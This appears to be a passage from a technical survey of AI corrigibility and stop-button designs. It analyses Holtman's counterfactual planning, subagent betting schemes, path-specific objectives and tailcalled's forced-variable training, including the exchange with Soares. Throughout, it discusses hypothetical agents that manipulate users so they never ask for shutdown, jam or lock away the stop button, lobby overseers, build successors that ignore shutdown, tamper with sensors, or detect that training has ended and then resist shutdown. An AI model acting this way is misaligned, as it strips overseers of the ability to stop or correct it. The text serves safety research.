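Suppose a user gains 1 if the chatbot continues when they want it to, loses 4 if it continues when they don't, and gets 0 if it stops. Without manipulation, the average is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. With manipulation, a quarter of users want the chatbot to stop but don't ask, and the average falls to 0.5 − 1/4 × 4 = −0.5. Users would be better off if the chatbot always shut down.

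The chatbot manipulates people for the extra 0.1. Its objective ignores the effect on requests, so the missing requests are a side effect. An agent that is indifferent to whether people press the button is also indifferent to whether they know enough to decide, so the chatbot would not explain its plans honestly if doing so lowered its objective by 0.05.

Two subagents with vetoes would make the same choice. Manipulation raises the work subagent's expected utility from 1 to 1.1. The shutdown subagent is certain that a request will arrive and that the chatbot will obey it, so it expects a utility of 0 either way and has no reason to veto manipulation.

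Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that solves this by brute force, maximising the agent's reward with obedience, vigilance and caution as fixed constraints. But to check whether a human is vigilant, the agent has to know what is good for that human, and an agent that knew this could pursue it directly and would hardly need a stop button. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human or training agents to describe the consequences of their plans. Carey (2024) repeats the result in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* and concludes that no algorithm yet gives an agent a reason to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

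### A third subagent that knows the odds

Taylor pointed out that Wentworth and Lorell's agent, like the one with the die, would lose money to anyone who knows that presses depend on what people want. One repair, suggested in a comment, is to add a third subagent that keeps the original causal model, in which people press the button for reasons. It wouldn't care what the agent does and would only try to make money by betting against the other two. Its bets would make the agent's overall odds realistic again. The commenter acknowledged that this subagent might want to influence the button, and found no good argument either way.

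Whether it does depends on which bets it has made. The shutdown subagent will pay almost 1 for a claim that pays 1 if the button goes down. If the third subagent sells it such a claim for 0.90, its expected profit is 0.90 − 0.099 = 0.801. If the button can't go down, its profit is 0.90. The third subagent would therefore pay up to 0.099 per claim to have the button jammed, and the other two would agree to this for a small fee.

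If the third subagent also sells the work subagent an equal number of claims that pay 1 if the button stays up, the incentive disappears, because it collects 1.80 and pays out 1 for each pair of claims whether or not the button is pressed. However, Wentworth and Lorell want the work subagent to have most of the bargaining power. If that means more money to bet with, the third subagent would sell more claims on the button staying up than on a press, and would profit if someone pressed it. Designers could try to require balanced bets, but a trader bound by that rule can't do much to correct the odds.

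### The operator's own choice

Wentworth and Lorell tentatively suggest why an agent should cut the button off from its causes. Operators deciding whether to press the button compare what would happen if they did with what would happen if they didn't. They treat the button as something they set, just as causal decision theory treats an agent's action. If different parts of a larger system intervene on different variables, they may make trades that leave the whole system worse off. A part that serves the operators should therefore intervene on the same variable as they do.

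On this view, do(pressed) naturally stands for one of the options the operator is considering. But the operator knows why they are considering it, while the shutdown subagent performs the same intervention without the operator's reasons. The operator and the subagent can therefore expect different results from the same plan, even though they intervene on the same variable.

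## Planning in a deliberately altered model of the world

Wentworth and Lorell's two subagents each plan with a false model of the button and then have to agree on what to do. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead uses one planner and two models. One model, the learning world, describes the agent in its real surroundings, where it acts and records what happens. The other, the planning world, starts as the agent's forecast of those surroundings, and the designer then deliberately alters it. At every time step, the agent works out the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real world.

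The simplest alteration is to end the planning world after a fixed number of steps, say 20. The agent may run for years, but it never acts for the sake of a benefit more than 20 steps away. It can still predict later events as well as before, but it doesn't use those predictions when it plans, so it doesn't have to believe that the world is about to end.

### Changing where the reward comes from

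Holtman's main example is a paperclip-making agent with an input terminal. People will probably get the first reward function wrong, so the terminal lets them type in a better one at any time. At each step, the agent's reward comes from whichever function the terminal is sending.

Suppose the agent can do one of two things. Making paperclips earns 10 in the first step and up to 10 in the second. Typing in a new reward function earns nothing in the first step, but the new function then pays 10^10000 regardless of what happens. If γ is the discount on later rewards, an agent that plans with an accurate model compares

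- making paperclips: 10 + γ · 10, at most
- typing in the new function: 0 + γ · 10^10000

and starts typing. It would also fight anyone who stood in the way, because even a 1% chance of winning is worth about 10^9998.

Holtman removes this incentive by redrawing some of the arrows in the causal graph. Let I_t be the signal from the terminal at step t, and X_t everything else in the agent's surroundings. The signal is itself a reward function, so I_t(X_t, X_{t+1}) is the reward it gives for the change from one step to the next. In the altered model, every reward depends on the first signal:

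- accurate model: the sum over t of γ^t · I_t(X_t, X_{t+1})
- altered model: the sum over t of γ^t · I_0(X_t, X_{t+1})

Typing in a new function now earns 0 in the first step and at most 10 in the second, because the old function still counts paperclips. Making paperclips earns 10 in the first step and up to 10 in the second, so the agent makes paperclips.

The real terminal still works, because the agent builds a new planning world at every step. If people type in a new function at noon, the noon signal becomes I_0 in the next planning world and the agent follows it from then on. Until noon, the agent plans as if its reward function will never change.

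An earlier design in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) produces the same behaviour by adding a compensating term, of the kind Armstrong invented, to the agent's utility function. The diagrams make it easier to see why the agent leaves the terminal alone. An agent is indifferent to a variable if the agent's expected utility stays the same whatever probability distribution we give that variable. If the agent's actions can affect the variable, the agent is guaranteed to be indifferent to it when no path of arrows leads from the actions through the variable to a reward.

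This indifference can make the agent waste effort, as Holtman shows with a simulated car factory. People switch the agent from making petrol cars to making electric cars after the sixth step. If the agent can build extra petrol machinery in the sixth step, it stops production to do so and then never uses the machinery, although it has a perfect forecast of the switch. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares the agent to civil servants who keep granting subsidies under a failing policy until the day the policy ends. The blindness is intentional because it keeps the agent from spending resources on preventing the switch, just as a project team that plans as if its goals were permanent doesn't spend its budget on lobbying managers to keep them.

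### Whether a specification has to refer to anything

Holtman distinguishes between using a model as a theory and using it as a specification. The example is a game in which a player throws two dice and adds up the numbers. Suppose the player throws two ones and writes down 12. This refutes the model if it is a theory of the game, but if it is a specification, the player has made a mistake. Pearl mostly uses causal models as theories, but Holtman uses them to specify agents. The fact that real rewards depend on later signals is therefore not an objection to the altered model. The designer knows about this dependence and has specified an agent that plans as if it didn't exist.

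Holtman's altered model answers part of the question about reference. In the earlier designs, do(pressed) stood for a press that nothing caused, and it was unclear what would count as one. Holtman's model doesn't set the later signals, so people in the planning world can still change them by typing. It removes only the link from later signals to rewards. That link is part of the agent's design, so a designer can change it without imagining an uncaused event.

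Holtman requires the rest of the planning world, whose starting state and rules come from machine learning, to approximate the real world. A function that counts paperclips gives a meaningless number if nothing in the learned state corresponds to paperclips. Holtman accepts that a mathematical model describes a particular world only once someone has specified how its variables relate to things that can be observed in that world. The designer also has to decide where the alteration stops, which in this example means deciding what belongs to the signal and what belongs to the terminal.

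### The signal and the scrap metal

I_t stands only for the digital signal that reaches the agent's processor. The agent isn't indifferent to the terminal's atoms, which belong to X_t. If the current function counts paperclips, the terminal is a convenient source of scrap metal, and the agent could also use its parts to repair its sensors.

Holtman's remedy is to make the terminal an unattractive source of parts. Designers can put it far from the factory and keep a steady supply of scrap and spare parts closer by. The learning system produces most of the planning world, so designers can't just write these facts into it. They have to make them true in the real world and rely on the agent to learn them.

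It is hard to say in physical terms where the signal ends. The proof in the 2020 paper assumes that changing the copy of the signal inside the processor would affect nothing outside it, except through the agent's actions. Strictly, no sensor elsewhere could then read that copy. A sensor inside the terminal would be allowed, even if its reading always matched the copy. Holtman found this condition surprisingly hard to state in ordinary language, and took this as a reason to doubt that people can build anything that corresponds cleanly to the agent in the model. A version with machine learning, later in the same paper, omits the condition.

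### People whose terminal does nothing

The alteration also affects the people in the planning world. When they type in a new reward function, the agent carries on as before, so they may conclude that it is broken.

In the car factory, the first reward function gives 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one, and the agent makes ten cars per step. In the planning world, people try to update the function after the sixth step. The agent goes on making petrol cars, and about three steps later the people attack the factory and wreck the petrol machinery. The agent can delay them by L steps if it lobbies them, which means giving up one petrol car. Each step of delay adds 10 to the agent's reward, because it makes ten petrol cars instead of ten electric ones. If we ignore discounting, lobbying therefore increases the agent's total reward when L is greater than 0.2.

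In Holtman's simulations, the agent lobbied people to postpone the real update at every tested value of L from 0.4 to 0.8, even though the people had a working terminal and would never have attacked. Taylor's die caused the same problem because it made the agent plan for people's reactions to a broken button. Agents with an L of 1 or more did not lobby, because their lobbying was so effective that they could plan to leave it until after the people had tried the terminal. By then, the real agent had a new reward function.

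A stop button that works only in the real world has a similar weakness. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that plans in a model of the world where pressing the button does nothing, so it gains nothing directly by blocking the button. But it might consider threatening people to make them help produce paperclips, and if it models people well, it would predict that threats work better when people can't reach the button.

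One way to discourage such fights is to edit the planning world so that the people in it have powerful weapons or allies, and the agent expects to lose. Holtman warns that this edit could make the input-terminal agent more dangerous, because the people in its planning world already have a reason to attack it.

### What ties an opaque model to the world

A learned planning world may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a terminal or a paperclip. In the extreme case it is nearly a black box, and designers can extract only predictions of what the agent's sensors will read. Holtman proposes a criterion for grounding these predictions that uses two functions. One, sr, takes a real state and returns the sensor readings in it. The other, srp, takes a state of the planning world and returns the corresponding predicted readings. For every starting state and every action a, two things must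 hold with probability 1:

- sr(real state now) ≈ srp(planning state now)
- sr(real state after a) ≈ srp(planning state after a)

Taco Cohen's condition for the robot and its dominoes has a similar form, but it compares the model with the true physical state, whereas Holtman's compares the model only with readings, which an engineer can check.

Holtman's criterion has to cover every action, because the agent's record contains only the actions it took. A model could match that record perfectly while containing a simulation of the agent's own processor that controls the agent's arms. The model would then make the same prediction whatever action the planner tried. Such a model fails the criterion because it is wrong about the actions the agent didn't take. Testing every combination of state and action is impossible in a complex world, so in practice Holtman relies on the learning system to favor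 simpler models and on random actions to make the record more varied.

Even a model that meets the criterion is tied only to readings. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the number to the processor's input registers, and the reward is the number the model predicts for those registers. The agent can then raise its reward by making paperclips, by altering the sensor or by writing a large number into the registers. The last two are versions of the delusion box. A more accurate model makes them easier to find, because it may include the processor and show how to reach the registers.

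Holtman's first remedy is to limit the reward an agent can get by tampering. If the designer caps the reward at 5,000 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, no plan can yield more than 50,000 in total. The designer can then put alarm sensors around the counter and the processor, and set the penalty for triggering them at 200 times that total, or 10 million. A plan with a 1% chance of triggering them gains at most 50,000 but has an expected penalty of 100,000.

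The alarms produce readings too, so an agent might find an easy way to fool them. Holtman suggests adding a honeypot, a button in a third protected area with a lower penalty for intruders. Pressing it earns more reward than any other form of tampering, so an agent that can fool the alarms should go there first. Pressing the button shuts the agent down in the real world, but the model the agent plans with leaves this out, so the agent has no reason to disable the shutdown beforehand.

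Designers have more options if the learned model is a readable list of objects and their positions. They can check directly whether anything has entered a protected area. They can also add a strong barrier around the processor in the planning world instead of building a real one. But misleading sensor data could still make the listed positions wrong.

### Whether the agent builds successors that resist shutdown

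The first version of the design appeared in Holtman (2019), *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, which says that this version meets all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements, including the requirement that the agent build only agents that also obey shutdown commands. When a commenter mentioned the paper in the discussion of the two-subagent design, Wentworth replied that Holtman's design basically doesn't work, because the agent would create successors that resist shutdown.

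The 2019 agent runs the same car factory, but with a button instead of the terminal. After the button is pressed, each petrol car earns a reward of −2 and each electric car still earns 1. At the press, the agent receives the value of continuing under the old reward function minus the value of continuing under the new one. Before the press, it therefore plans as if it will follow the old function forever. Wentworth argued that such an agent should prefer successors that also follow the old function forever.

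The commenter pointed to one of Holtman's simulations, in which the agent can build a second production line that makes only petrol cars and is run by a subagent. The agent can build either a subagent that obeys a stop signal or one that costs the same but can't process the signal. With the compensation alone, the agent was indifferent between the two. When Holtman added a penalty term to the reward function, the agent built the one that could be stopped.

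When asked for a case that the simulations missed, Wentworth proposed one in which the agent makes a single choice at the start. It can build a machine that makes one petrol car per step forever, or one that makes petrol cars until someone presses the button and electric cars after that. Wentworth claimed that an agent with only the compensation would prefer the first machine. He also expected, with less confidence, that the penalty would make no difference.

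The two examples differ in what stops the machine. Holtman's subagent stops when the main agent sends a signal. Before a button press, the main agent plans as if it will never want to send that signal, so it places no value on the subagent's ability to receive it. Wentworth's second machine responds to the button directly. With Holtman's discount of 0.9 per step, the machine that ignores the button is worth 20 under the old reward function, while the machine that obeys it is worth about 14.7 if the press comes after six steps. Wentworth is therefore right that the agent with only the compensation will build the machine that ignores the button.

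The penalty should reverse this choice. Holtman introduced it because the agent had let its electric-car machinery break down, since the agent had no use for that machinery before a button press. The penalty subtracts 10,000 in any step where an agent that took over with the new reward function could expect less than 5. The machine that ignores the button is worth −20 under the new function, so the penalty would continue forever. With the machine that obeys the button, the penalty stops at the press, because a future of electric cars is worth 10. On these figures, the agent builds the machine that obeys.

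Wentworth also suspected a mistake in Holtman's proof that the agent protects its shutdown goal, but the proof and Wentworth's example can both be correct, because the proof is about changes to the agent's own reward function and doesn't involve a separate machine. When the button is pressed, the compensation subtracts everything the agent could have earned under the original shutdown goal. If the agent has replaced that goal, it earns less by the original standard but has the same amount subtracted, so it does better to keep the goal.

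The penalty protects only what the new reward function measures. In Holtman's example, a subagent makes petrol engines and the function counts finished cars, so an engine plant that nobody can stop incurs no penalty. Holtman expects a capable agent to keep control of its subagents anyway, because it will be unsure which subgoals it will need later. That is plausible for engines, but it depends on the agent's uncertainty, and it gives people no control beyond what the agent wants for itself. In the 2021 paper, Holtman describes the general problem of stopping subagents in an emergency as "still unsolved".

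### Two other ways to ignore a causal route

Holtman's agent ignores any effect its actions have on reward through the terminal signal. Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already proposed another way to ignore such an effect. Their agent estimates how likely a button press is, given its own behaviour, but treats that probability as fixed when it compares actions.

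| Action | Utility if the button is up | Utility if it is down | Actual state of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 0 | 10 | Up |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 | Down |
| Make 10 paperclips | 10 | 0 | Down |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | 9 | 0 | Up |

No single action is stable. If the agent always makes 10 paperclips, people always press the button, and the agent would then do better to shut down. If it always shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would then do better to make paperclips. The stable solution is to do each half the time. When the button is pressed with probability 1/2, making 10 paperclips and shutting down both seem to be worth 5, while the other two actions seem to be worth 2.5 and 4.5.

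As intended, the agent neither destroys the button nor presses it. However, it shuts down exactly when nobody has asked it to and makes paperclips exactly when somebody will press the button, so its actual utility is always 0.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests taking the probability of a button press from a separate reference policy instead of the agent's own behaviour. A commenter replied that if people wouldn't press the button under the reference policy, the agent would be sure that the button will stay unpressed and wouldn't look at it. Another pointed out that the agent could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. This is the same trick as the one with the coin and the mechanical arm, and it works because the proposal still conditions on the state of the button.

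Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, offer a more general method that covers Taylor and Olah's proposal as a special case. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent scores each action by its expected utility when

- the delicate variables behave as they would have after a default action
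- everything else responds to the action under consideration

In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1. The short route gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the robot could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them in and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default is that they stay put, the robot plans as though the short route will stay blocked, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route, because it plans from where the person actually is, just as Holtman's agent plans from the latest signal.

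The designer has to choose the default. The simplest choice is to freeze the delicate variables at their current values, which is in effect what Holtman does with the reward function. The designer can also write a rule for how these variables normally change, or simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. Farquhar and colleagues consider the last option the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

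An agent with no incentive to change something may still change it. For example, an agent that was indifferent to its stop button could still bury it under a pile of boxes. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in a simulated article recommender, where users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The objective slowed the drift in users' tastes without making the recommendations noticeably less accurate, but tastes drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

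The method also requires a causal graph that separates the delicate variables from the rest, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world this way. When effects extend over more than one step, experiments can't determine the score, because it combines what follows from one action with what would have happened to the delicate variables after another. Nobody can take both actions in the same situation, but a designer can simulate both by running the situation twice with the same random numbers.

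## Training a policy where a variable is forced

Holtman's agent alters its model every time it plans. A designer can instead alter the simulated worlds in which an AI trains, then deploy the trained policy (a rule for choosing actions) in the real world. *Stop button* (2021), posted under the name tailcalled, proposes this for the shutdown problem. It fixes whether people want to press the button, while Wentworth and Lorell's subagents treat the button's state as fixed.

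### Two families of simulated people

Let W be the variable "a human wants to press the button". Let B be a score for the button going down and the AI shutting down soon afterwards, say within a minute, and let U_N be the utility of normal work, as before. The policy should maximise

E[B | do(W = yes)] + E[U_N | do(W = no)]

Carey and Everitt's causal indifference has almost the same form, but tailcalled adds a way to train for it. The simulation links a model of physics to a model of how people decide. The physics model supplies what a simulated person sees, and the person model's decisions move that person's body. To force W, the designer swaps in a person who wants to press the button, or one who never does, whatever the AI has done. Training runs scenarios both ways and adjusts the policy to increase B when the person wants to press the button and U_N when the person never does. In some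 runs the swap comes partway through, so the policy's early observations don't show which kind of scenario it is in.

Suppose a prompt shutdown and a full run of normal work are each worth 10, and frightening people costs 0.5 in lost work.

| Policy | B, if people want a stop | U_N, if they don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the button away and work | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button at once | 10 | 0 | 10 |
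| Work, but let people press | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Frighten people, then work but let them press | 10 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| Build a copy with no button, then press the button | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The policy gains nothing by frightening people, because that doesn't change what they want. Their behaviour is also its only evidence about which score applies, so it has reason to watch them and to keep the button within their reach. The two subagents would have accepted a vault with no people in it, but here people who wanted a stop couldn't get into the vault, and B would be 0.

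The last row is a serious failure. The copy does the normal work while the original shuts down, so the policy gets the maximum score in both families without paying attention to people. tailcalled calls this the main flaw in the proposal and thinks that fixing it requires a separate measure of how much the AI changes the world. In one of the post's scenarios, the AI stops on request while its drones go on to kill everybody, and both scores are still high.

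The post lists other drawbacks. The AI might monitor people obsessively for any sign that they want to press, or keep them alive in conditions worse than death so that they can still express a wish. If "no human wants to press" covers all of humanity, one person who wants to press is enough to stop the AI.

The problem of the flattering chatbot also seems to remain. If a simulated person wants the AI to stop, flattery doesn't change that, so training doesn't discourage flattery that would keep real people from ever wanting it to stop.

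### Monday and Tuesday

The main critic in the comments was Nate Soares (username So8res), who co-wrote the 2015 paper on corrigibility. He describes two days in the life of such an AI.

On Monday, nobody wants to stop the agent, but its work is going badly and shutting down would now score better. It considers frightening people into pressing the button but decides against it, because a wish it causes is not a forced wish, and only forced wishes determine which score applies.

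On Tuesday, the AI's work involves preparing to kill everyone, and people who see this want to stop it. The AI reasons, as it did on Monday, that their wish has an ordinary cause and so doesn't count, and it locks the doors to the shutdown button. Soares asks how an ordinary wish can give the AI a reason to shut down on Tuesday without giving it a reason to produce such a wish on Monday.

tailcalled replies that the policy doesn't reason about forced wishes at all. On Monday, it has no tendency to frighten people because doing so never made any difference in training. On Tuesday, a locked door would lose points in the first family, where people need to reach the button. Training could remove that loss in three ways. The policy might never lock the door, it might lock it only when nobody wants a stop, or it might lock it whenever it detects that the wish is unforced.

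The third policy would be dangerous, but tailcalled argues that it would do badly in training. The simulation first lets the AI act, including in ways that would make people oppose it, and then forces people to want to press the button. The policy therefore encounters forced wishes that seem to have good reasons behind them, and it loses points if it locks the door. If people already want to press the button, forcing them to want it changes nothing.

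That last claim is correct for a single episode if people would have kept wanting a stop anyway. It is wrong about probabilities, because forcing a wish, like forcing a press, changes how often the wish occurs with each kind of reason. A policy that reasons about where a wish came from could still treat the two kinds differently. The reply succeeds if training produces a simpler rule that doesn't depend on people's reasons, such as "let people press whenever they try".

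### Looking for signs of forcing

Soares doubts that a very capable policy would stop at the simple rule. Training on other tasks, such as managing construction projects, rewards general habits like working out what is going on, and the policy also applies these habits in situations where they were never directly rewarded. For example, evolution selected for inventiveness and enjoyment of sex, and the two together led people to invent condoms, though evolution never selected for that specifically.

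Such a policy might notice that simulated people obey ordinary cause and effect, except that nothing it does affects whether they want to stop it. After release, it would look for this exception and not find it. It could conclude that training is over and that the variable its objective depends on "does not appear to exist". Soares imagines it preparing for the forcing to resume and preventing people from shutting it down in the meantime.

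The disagreement is partly about which of two goals the policy has learned:

- let people press when they want to
- let people press when the simulator makes them want to

Every wish in training is forced, so both goals earn the same score, just as the number on the magic box always matched the number in the camera image. In the real world, only the first goal still determines what the policy should do. In training, do(W = yes) has a definite meaning because it replaces one program with another. That replacement happens only inside the simulator, whereas Taylor's die would still be attached to the button after release.

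Adding episodes with unforced wishes would separate the two goals, but the score in those episodes would have to depend on what people want, and the AI could then raise its score by changing what they want. This is tailcalled's stated reason for forcing the variable in every episode.

Soares also argues that training would reward the policy for frightening people to find out which score applies. If they run for the button, it is the first family's, and if they don't, it is the second's. Whether this test works depends on how the simulator forces the wish. If it steps in only when people are about to depart from the script, frightened people in the first family press at once for ordinary reasons, while those in the second are held back, so frightening them reveals the family early. If the simulator controls the wish throughout, people press at the same moment whether or not they are frightened,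 and the test reveals nothing. tailcalled meant the simulator to control the wish throughout, which answers the objection. But this also makes simulated people less like real ones, so the policy has more differences to notice after its release.

Soares and tailcalled eventually came closer to agreement. Soares restated the idea as an AI that is certain its actions cannot affect whether people will want to stop it. The AI is scored on B if that desire ever passes a threshold, and on normal work otherwise. Soares found no quick way to break this version and counted it as progress, but still doubted that the proposed training would produce such a belief. tailcalled pointed out that if the desire varied at random forever, it would almost certainly pass the threshold at some point, so the AI would press the button at once.

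Even if training produced the belief, other people could exploit it. Soares suggests betting the AI that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts to act alarmingly. The AI thinks its behaviour doesn't affect whether they will want to, so it accepts odds that are much too low. Taylor's agent had a similar weakness.

Researchers who test current language models, including Højmark and colleagues, already take precautions to keep the models from detecting the test. This makes it more plausible that a policy could notice artificial conditions. But recognising a test is different from noticing that one causal link is missing, and neither determines what the policy would do next.

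### When people keep reacting

In a follow-up post, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, tailcalled accepts that Soares's objection is strong for anything more complicated than a stop button. The example is an AI that orders food for a meetup. In each training episode, the designer secretly picks a food, simulated people mention at random moments that they want it, and the AI scores well if they get it. The AI can only find out the choice from what they say, so it learns to listen to them.

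At a real meetup, people object to a food just after the AI suggests it. Suppose that in training only one objection in ten happens to come within a minute of a relevant suggestion, while in reality all of them do. A single well-timed objection is then 10 times as likely in reality as in training, and five in a row are 100,000 times as likely. By then the AI has overwhelming evidence that people are reacting to it, so their objections are not evidence of a secret choice and the AI has no reason to respect them.

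tailcalled at first thought that a neural network would simply learn an exception for this kind of human behaviour. The trouble is that training hardly tests the exception. With the same numbers, only one series of five objections in 100,000 consists entirely of such coincidences. A policy that abandons the exception after five well-timed objections therefore loses almost nothing in training, although it would fail at nearly every real meetup.

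tailcalled thinks that the stop button mostly escapes this problem, because the AI shuts down at the first sign that somebody wants it to and sees only one reaction. That is a reasonable defence if the first reaction is a press. But people may ask worried questions or start to supervise the AI more closely long before they want to stop it, and these reactions also depend on what it does. The simulation would have to make them realistic without letting them reveal that the wish itself is forced.

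The follow-up considers two remedies. Designers could score the policy by its worst case instead of its average, but the worst cases are likely to be extreme and unhelpful. They could also make the forced behaviour more like real reactions, but this tends to give the AI control over when people react, which the forcing was supposed to prevent. tailcalled found no solution that would scale.

### What a robust agent has to learn

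Soares assumes that a capable policy will learn how its world really works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result of this kind. An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If regret stays low under a large enough set of changes to the agent's environment, one can reconstruct from its choices an approximate causal model of everything that influences its utility. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent in almost all environments. When regret is small but not zero, the error grows in proportion to it, and the model may omit weak causal links.

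An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. An agent that can control an outcome despite disturbances has to account for the outcome's causes, the causes of those causes, and so on.

Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, give an example that shows how the reconstruction works. An agent has to guess whether A is 0 or 1. When B is 0, A is 0 with probability 0.7, but the experimenter doesn't know this. With probability q the experimenter sets B to 0, and otherwise sets A to 1, and the agent knows q. Guessing 0 is then correct with probability 0.7q, so an optimal agent switches its guess from 1 to 0 when

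0.7q = 0.5, or q = 5/7

The experimenter can calculate the probability of 0.7 from the value of q at which the guess switches. Repeating the procedure with B set to 1 gives 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B affects A.

The theorem requires an agent to do well under every change of a kind Richens and Everitt call a local intervention, and under every random mixture of these changes. A local intervention replaces the value of one of the environment's variables according to a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable. It might set a temperature to 20 degrees, add 5 degrees to whatever the temperature would have been, or swap "yes" and "no". The agent learns which change has occurred but can't practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment, and who must judge their risks correctly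 without experimenting on them.

tailcalled's training falls well short of this. It forces one variable, W, and always cuts the link from the AI's behaviour to W. A policy can therefore get a perfect score without representing that link. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results that require low regret only on average over a set of prediction tasks. Nayebi's agents in effect bet on how often an action will lead to a given result, and good bets require good predictions. But no theorem of this kind, Nayebi notes, can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test.

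This gives tailcalled some support, since the policy can succeed in training without discovering that real people react to it. But a policy that has learned from other tasks how people respond to dangerous machines could still work out that they would respond to it the same way.

Another reason Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply to the stop-button case is that it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility through the environment, such as classifying images. In the stop-button case, the AI's behaviour changes what people do, and that changes its utility. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks where actions do affect the environment. An earlier workshop version, the source of the guessing example, requires the experimenter to already know the action's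 direct effects. If the AI's behaviour affects W directly, those effects include the link that tailcalled's training removes.

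## Keeping a variable tied to the same thing as the model changes

An agent that keeps learning may replace the causal model in which its designers defined the variable "button pressed". The old variable may then match several variables in the new model, or none. The agent's objective is still defined in terms of the old variable, so something has to determine what the objective refers to in the new model.

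### One variable becomes four

Suppose the old model has a single variable, "pressed", and a better model describes the mechanism in more detail. Pushing the button's cap closes an electrical contact, which raises the voltage at the far end of a line. A program there then sets a flag in the agent's memory, and the flag starts the shutdown. The old do(pressed) could now mean any of four interventions: do(cap = down), do(contact = closed), do(voltage = high) or do(flag = set).

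While everything works, the choice among the four interventions makes no difference to a subagent that cares only about whether the agent shuts down, because all four end with the flag set. If someone then cuts the line, and a shutdown adds 10 points while repairing the line subtracts 1, the options score as follows.

| Intervention | Leave the line cut | Repair the line |
|---|---|---|
| do(cap = down) | 0 | 9 |
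| do(contact = closed) | 0 | 9 |
| do(voltage = high) | 10 | 9 |
| do(flag = set) | 10 | 9 |

If the line is cut, a subagent that intervenes on the cap or the contact has it repaired. One that intervenes on the voltage or the flag leaves it cut, so people can no longer stop the agent with the button. Other faults distinguish the cap from the contact and the voltage from the flag. If the linkage under the cap breaks, only do(cap = down) gives the subagent a reason to mend it. If the program that reads the line crashes, every intervention except do(flag = set) gives the subagent a reason to restart it.

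Designers would probably choose the cap, since operators push it. But if the designers later add a radio command that sets the flag directly, a subagent that plans under do(cap = down) will see no use for the radio receiver, because it plans as if the cap is already down and the shutdown follows from that.

### Settling the bet

In the two-subagent design, a contract gives control to the shutdown subagent if somebody presses the button and to the work subagent otherwise. Wentworth and Lorell left open how to ensure that such bets still resolve properly as the subagents learn more. If an operator pushes the cap while the line is cut, the cap is down and the contact is closed, but the voltage is low and the flag is unset. The shutdown subagent can then cite the first two variables as evidence that it has won, and the work subagent can cite the other two.

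A disagreement between the subagents about the variable can do harm even if the line is intact. Suppose the contract depends on the cap. The shutdown subagent plans under do(cap = down), but the work subagent has come to read "not pressed" as do(flag = unset). Setting the flag doesn't change anything earlier in the chain, so the work subagent still expects people to push the cap with probability 0.099 and values the contract at 0.901 × 10 = 9.01. Jamming the cap would be worth 9.5, which is the full 10 minus 0.5 for the jamming. The shutdown subagent is certain that the cap will be down whatever anyone does to it, so it has no reason to veto the jam. The values 9.01 and 9.5 are the same ones that led the agent to jam the button in the original stop-button problem.

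If the contract depended on the flag instead, the work subagent would be certain of winning and gain nothing from the jam. The shutdown subagent would still want the line intact, because it would expect the pushed cap to set the flag. The designers therefore have to keep track of the variables the two subagents intervene on and the variable that settles the contract as the model changes.

### Translating a goal into a new model

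*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is an early attempt at a general method. An ontology here is the set of states in a model, and a crisis occurs when an agent adopts a new model in which its goal is undefined. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms may have no obvious meaning in a quantum model that doesn't treat atoms as basic.

De Blanc's solution is to translate each new state into a probability distribution over old states. If φ(o | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o, the translated utility is

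U_new(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) · U_old(o)

To find φ, the method also uses a map in the opposite direction. It translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back and compares it with the new model's prediction. It does the same starting from the old model, and compares the two models' predictions for the agent's sensors. It then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

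De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. In the best of ten searches, the new right-hand end corresponded to the old one, so the agent still goes there. The new middle place corresponded about equally to the two old inner places, so if the agent's goal had been the second place from the left, the middle place would have been worth about half as much as reaching that goal.

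The same method could translate "pressed" into the model with four variables. The translation is clear when all four agree. When the line is cut and the cap is down, the result depends on what the agent can sense. If it senses only the flag, its current and later readings match those for an unpressed button, so the translation would probably count the button as unpressed. A camera pointed at the cap would favor counting it as pressed. The method preserves what the old model predicted, which is not necessarily what its designers meant.

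De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. The method also requires an old model that people understood well enough to write a goal for.

### Goals about things that nobody observes

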